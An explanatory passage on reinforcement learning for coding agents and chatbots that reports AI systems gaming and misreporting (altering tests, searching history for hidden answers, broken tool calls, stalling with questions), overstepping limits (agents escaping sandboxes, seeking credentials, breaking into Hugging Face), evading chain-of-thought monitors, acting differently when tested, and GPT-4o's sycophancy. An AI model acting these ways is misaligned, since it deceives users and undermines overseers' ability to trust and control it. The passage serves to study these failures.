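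RL became more important with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a detailed technical paper, which gave other developers a blueprint, as Bergmann notes in *What is a reasoning model?*

Companies also used RL to train coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit programs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that coding suits RL partly because a computer is much easier to simulate faithfully than a robot's surroundings. A coding agent can practice on a copy of a real computer, where most commands do what they will do for a customer and no machine breaks if the agent makes a mistake. The simulator is therefore less of a weak point than it was for tokamaks and aircraft,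 and most of the trouble has come from the reward.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a made-up example, a coding agent has to repair a program that reports whether a year is a leap year. The program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, so it gets 1900 wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes four tests, for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

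| What the agent does | Tests passed | Program's answer for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the rule about centuries | 4 of 4 | Right |
| Adds an exception for the year 1900 only | 4 of 4 | Wrong |
| Changes the test for 1900 to expect the wrong answer | 4 of 4 | Wrong |
| Copies the official repair from the project's history | 4 of 4 | Right |

All four earn the same reward, so RL treats them as equally good. *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, uses the altered test to explain reward hacking and stresses that the term does not imply a human-like intention to cheat. Copying the official repair leaves a working program, but it gives the model no practice at repairing bugs that nobody has fixed.

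What the model learns depends on how often it finds an honest solution and how often it finds a shortcut that also earns the reward. Suppose that in 100 attempts at an easy task it finds an honest solution 90 times and a shortcut 5 times. Shortcuts then make up 5 of the 95 rewarded attempts, or about 5 percent. If it finds 2 honest solutions and 5 shortcuts on a hard task, shortcuts make up 5 of the 7 rewarded attempts, or about 71 percent, so training on that task mainly teaches shortcuts.

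Faulty tests are common in training data. Snowflake's report *Arctic-SWE* audited three public data sets and found that nearly a third of the programming tasks had tests that accepted a wrong repair. In comparisons where only the data differed, removing those tasks or strengthening their tests improved results on tasks outside the training set. The faulty rewards had therefore made models less capable as well as less honest.

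The software around the agent can also reward it by mistake. An agent acts through tool calls, short formatted commands that open a file or run a program. Snowflake's researchers sent 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public training systems, and most still ran because the software repaired them. In one training run, the researchers checked calls only after this repair. The reward climbed to about 75 percent, then began to collapse as formatting errors appeared. When they checked the model's raw output instead, the reward held at around 80 percent.

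The same fault can enter before RL begins. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba on a coding agent called ROME, found that some of the solutions stronger models had written for ROME to imitate passed their tests but contained logical errors. The engineers had a separate model check whether each set of tests covered the stated requirements, and human experts inspected a sample of the results.

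Better tests can remove the reward for a shortcut, but a trained model may still try it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models programming problems they had not seen, in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the stored data behind that history, and then the file system for a newer copy of the program or hidden tests. They differed in how often they did this and how far they went.

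Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers. The behavior is concentrated on hard problems, which fits that explanation, since shortcuts would earn most of the reward on those tasks. But a finished model's behavior is not enough to determine which part of its training produced it. Human programmers also search a project's history when they are stuck, and a model's training text contains many accounts of them doing so.

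More direct evidence comes from training itself. Cursor made practice tasks for its agent Composer 2.5 by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the agent to write it again. According to the website Random Chaos, the agent sometimes recovered the deleted material from files that other programming tools had left behind, including compiled Java code that it translated back into readable code.

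### Shortcuts that carry over to other tasks

A shortcut in a practice exercise does little harm unless training on it changes what the model does elsewhere. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul in 2026, in which models learned to exploit flaws during RL. The exploits carried over to new tasks, and the researchers could pass them on to other models. Exploits also became more frequent as the models became more capable.

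Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a related experiment in August 2026. According to Exame, the company trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes, which the model learned to exploit. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model then left an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials. Anthropic had built the environments to study this behavior, so the result shows that misbehavior learned in training can spread to other tasks, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

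In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* calls the break-in the most famous case of reward hacking. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The newest models take fewer shortcuts, at least in tests. TechRadar reports results from a benchmark in which the security company Gray Swan puts agents in 25 situations where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1 percent, while models from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, SpaceXAI and others had rates of 10 percent or more. Gray Swan considers a rate acceptable only if it is very close to zero,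 because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent with 100 chances a day would cheat about once a day at the lowest rate and four times at the rate of Anthropic's models.

However, models may cheat at different rates in real work than in tests. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Such a model might cheat less for a real customer than in training. A model that recognizes a test of honesty might instead behave well during the test and cheat more in real work.

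### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps, so developers can check them for shortcuts. Training that penalizes the written reasoning can undermine this check, because a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's safety report on the model of that name. To keep the model's reasoning useful for monitoring, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Even so, the model can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, though this lowers its performance on hard tasks.

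Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for errors that let the training process score models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In the most recent error, about 8 percent of the reasoning reached the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The 8 percent figure does not establish how much the models' reasoning changed as a result.

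### Side effects during agent training

A coding agent explores by running commands, which may affect systems outside its training environment. Alibaba's engineers trained ROME in sandboxes meant to isolate its commands from other systems, but *Let It Flow* reports that the company's firewall raised severe alerts about activity from the training servers. The engineers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a configuration error. The alerts kept returning, and when the engineers compared their times with the training records, they found that the agent had started the activity while running code. It had used the network and computing hardware in harmful, unauthorized ways that were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

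This is a failure of safe exploration in software, because the agent crossed its safety limit, the sandbox, during learning. It also resembles the negative side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The first warning came from a security system that had no connection to the reward, and a team watching only the agent's scores would have had no reason to investigate. The X-62A's monitor was similarly independent, as it used no information about the learned policy.

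The engineers attribute the behavior to RL, which can reinforce any action in a successful attempt, even one that did not contribute to the success. Confirming this would require comparing the model with its pre-RL version. The engineers responded to the incidents by sorting them into categories and writing practice tasks with hidden hazards, with examples of how to complete the tasks safely. This should help with similar hazards, but containing a new kind of side effect would again depend on the sandbox and the firewall.

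### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Most conversations have no equivalent of the tests that come with programming tasks, so part of the reward has to come from people's judgments. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

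The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

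A made-up example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training makes the honest reply more likely when the weight is below one-third and the flattering reply more likely when it is above, even though the two signals stay the same. OpenAI did not give the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

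Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but mostly to track overall progress.

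OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B test measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. A model that had learned to please raters without helping them would do well on such a test.

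The remaining check was expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version served as a backup controller, like the old rules in a cooling plant, but the decision to use it depended on people noticing a change in tone across millions of conversations rather than on a sensor reading crossing a limit.

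OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also said it would announce small updates and their known limitations.

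In its first account of the episode, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may discourage empty praise, which people can tire of. But as with recommenders, a longer horizon also increases the reward a policy can get by changing what users want, so developers still need to check how users are affected.

### Learning from live users at Cursor

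OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness only a few times a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of some of its models several times a day and trains them on how users respond. Its first system of this kind was Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and may suggest it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports that the system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

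Too many wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. An older solution, which a programmer found in the competing product GitHub Copilot in 2022, was a separate filter. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions with a score below 15 percent. Cursor instead put the choice into the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

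0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. The model therefore learns to stay silent below that level without anyone telling it the value of p.

Training follows the policy gradient, a formula for the change in the model that would raise its average reward fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model, J(θ) is the average reward, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability of suggestion a for code s. The symbol ∇ means the direction of steepest increase. The model becomes more likely to repeat a suggestion if its reward R is positive, and less likely if R is negative.

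The average is correct only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so data from earlier versions can't be used directly. YouTube's recommender corrected for this with importance weights, but Cursor collects new data. Releasing a version and gathering the responses for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, but were interrupted less often. For example, if they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790, accept 303 and reject 487 instead of 700.

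Acceptance rate can be a misleading measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that GitHub aimed for the highest possible rate with the original Copilot, which could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub added a measure of how many suggested characters users accept and keep. In Cursor's simplified reward, a closing bracket that users accept 95 percent of the time earns 0.70, while a whole function that they accept 40 percent of the time earns only 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size.

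This is exploration on real people, who reject many of the suggestions. As in HeartSteps, it is acceptable because a bad action takes only a moment of the user's attention. A suggestion enters the program only when the user presses a key to accept it.

### Reward hacks in a live system

Composer, Cursor's agent, has more freedom than Tab because it edits files and runs commands. Cursor also trains it on live use, because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can reproduce the programmer. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

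In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' programs 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward hacks that appeared during live training.

The first concerned broken tool calls. Cursor used to discard any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. With a 20 percent chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A discarded example has no effect on training, like a reward of 0, so a broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below one-half. Tab's reward deliberately includes the same option by giving 0 for making no suggestion. Composer's version was unintended, and Cursor removed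 it by counting broken calls as failures.

The second fault was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and unwritten code could not lower its score, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Wachi and Sui had described the same problem in a rover that stays safe by not moving.

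Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when their work isn't done, which alerts developers to the hack. This holds for broken calls and needless questions, which annoy users immediately.

The GPT-4o update is a counterexample to the claim by Jackson and colleagues, because users liked the responses that exploited the reward. Code can also please users while harming them. Composer usually receives the user's response within an hour, which may be before anyone finds a security flaw in a program that looks finished and stays in use for months. Jackson and colleagues make their claim only for rewards that capture what users want, but a hack that pleases users shows that such a reward can miss what is good for them. They expect agents to work alone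 for longer in future, which will make feedback rarer but base it on complete results.

### Whether a deployed policy should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed policies should keep learning, with Cursor Tab and Lyft's matching system as leading examples. They limit the claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward after release and whose surroundings are too complex for any training phase to cover. This excludes a checkers program that has solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn. Other systems, they say, have more to learn because of outside changes such as wear and situations that training did not include. The policy's own actions also change its surroundings, as when Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger and the driver ends up in a different part of the city. The owner's goals can change too, for example because of a new law or safety rule.

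Behdin and colleagues respond most carefully to the objection that test results hold only for the version engineers tested, a safety concern that also applied to the X-62A. They reply that fixed policies are not safe either, because conditions change after testing. A fixed policy then gets worse, or people have to retrain it, which has its own risks. They demonstrate the decline with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

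The reply shows that a fixed policy needs attention, but it does not show that a continually changing policy needs less. It also cites research on safe exploration and shielding as evidence that safety requires adaptation. Those methods limit what a learner may do while it adapts, and they require a model, a rule or a safe starting point, none of which anyone has for flattery. Cursor's figures do not resolve the question because they compare a new model with its predecessor. To measure the value of continued learning, Cursor would have to freeze one version and compare it with its successors over several months.

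The argument depends mostly on the reward being trustworthy, which is hard to check in advance. OpenAI had plenty of thumbs-down ratings and good reason to think that they usually meant something had gone wrong, yet the model became worse partly because it was trained on them. A policy that learned from those ratings continuously would have kept changing in the same direction until someone intervened.

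Composer's five-hour cycle is a compromise in which each version stays fixed while it is in service and the next must pass tests before release. Releasing every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. If one in ten were worse than its predecessor and the tests missed 5 percent of those, about nine worse versions a year would reach users, each for only a few hours. That may be tolerable in a code editor, where the user can undo an edit, but it would not be in a policy that sets insulin doses, because an overdose can harm the patient before the next version is ready.

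Small losses can also add up. If every version were 0.1 percent worse than the last, each comparison would probably miss the difference, but after 50 versions, or about ten days, the loss would be almost 5 percent. Also testing each version against a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

Behdin and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including continuous monitoring, live comparisons like Lyft's and a fallback policy that can take over when the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also advise companies to treat a model as continually evolving rather than as a series of numbered versions. This conflicts with Ghosh and colleagues' advice for health trials. Investigators can reproduce a harmful decision to find out what went wrong only if someone has saved the exact version of the model that made it.
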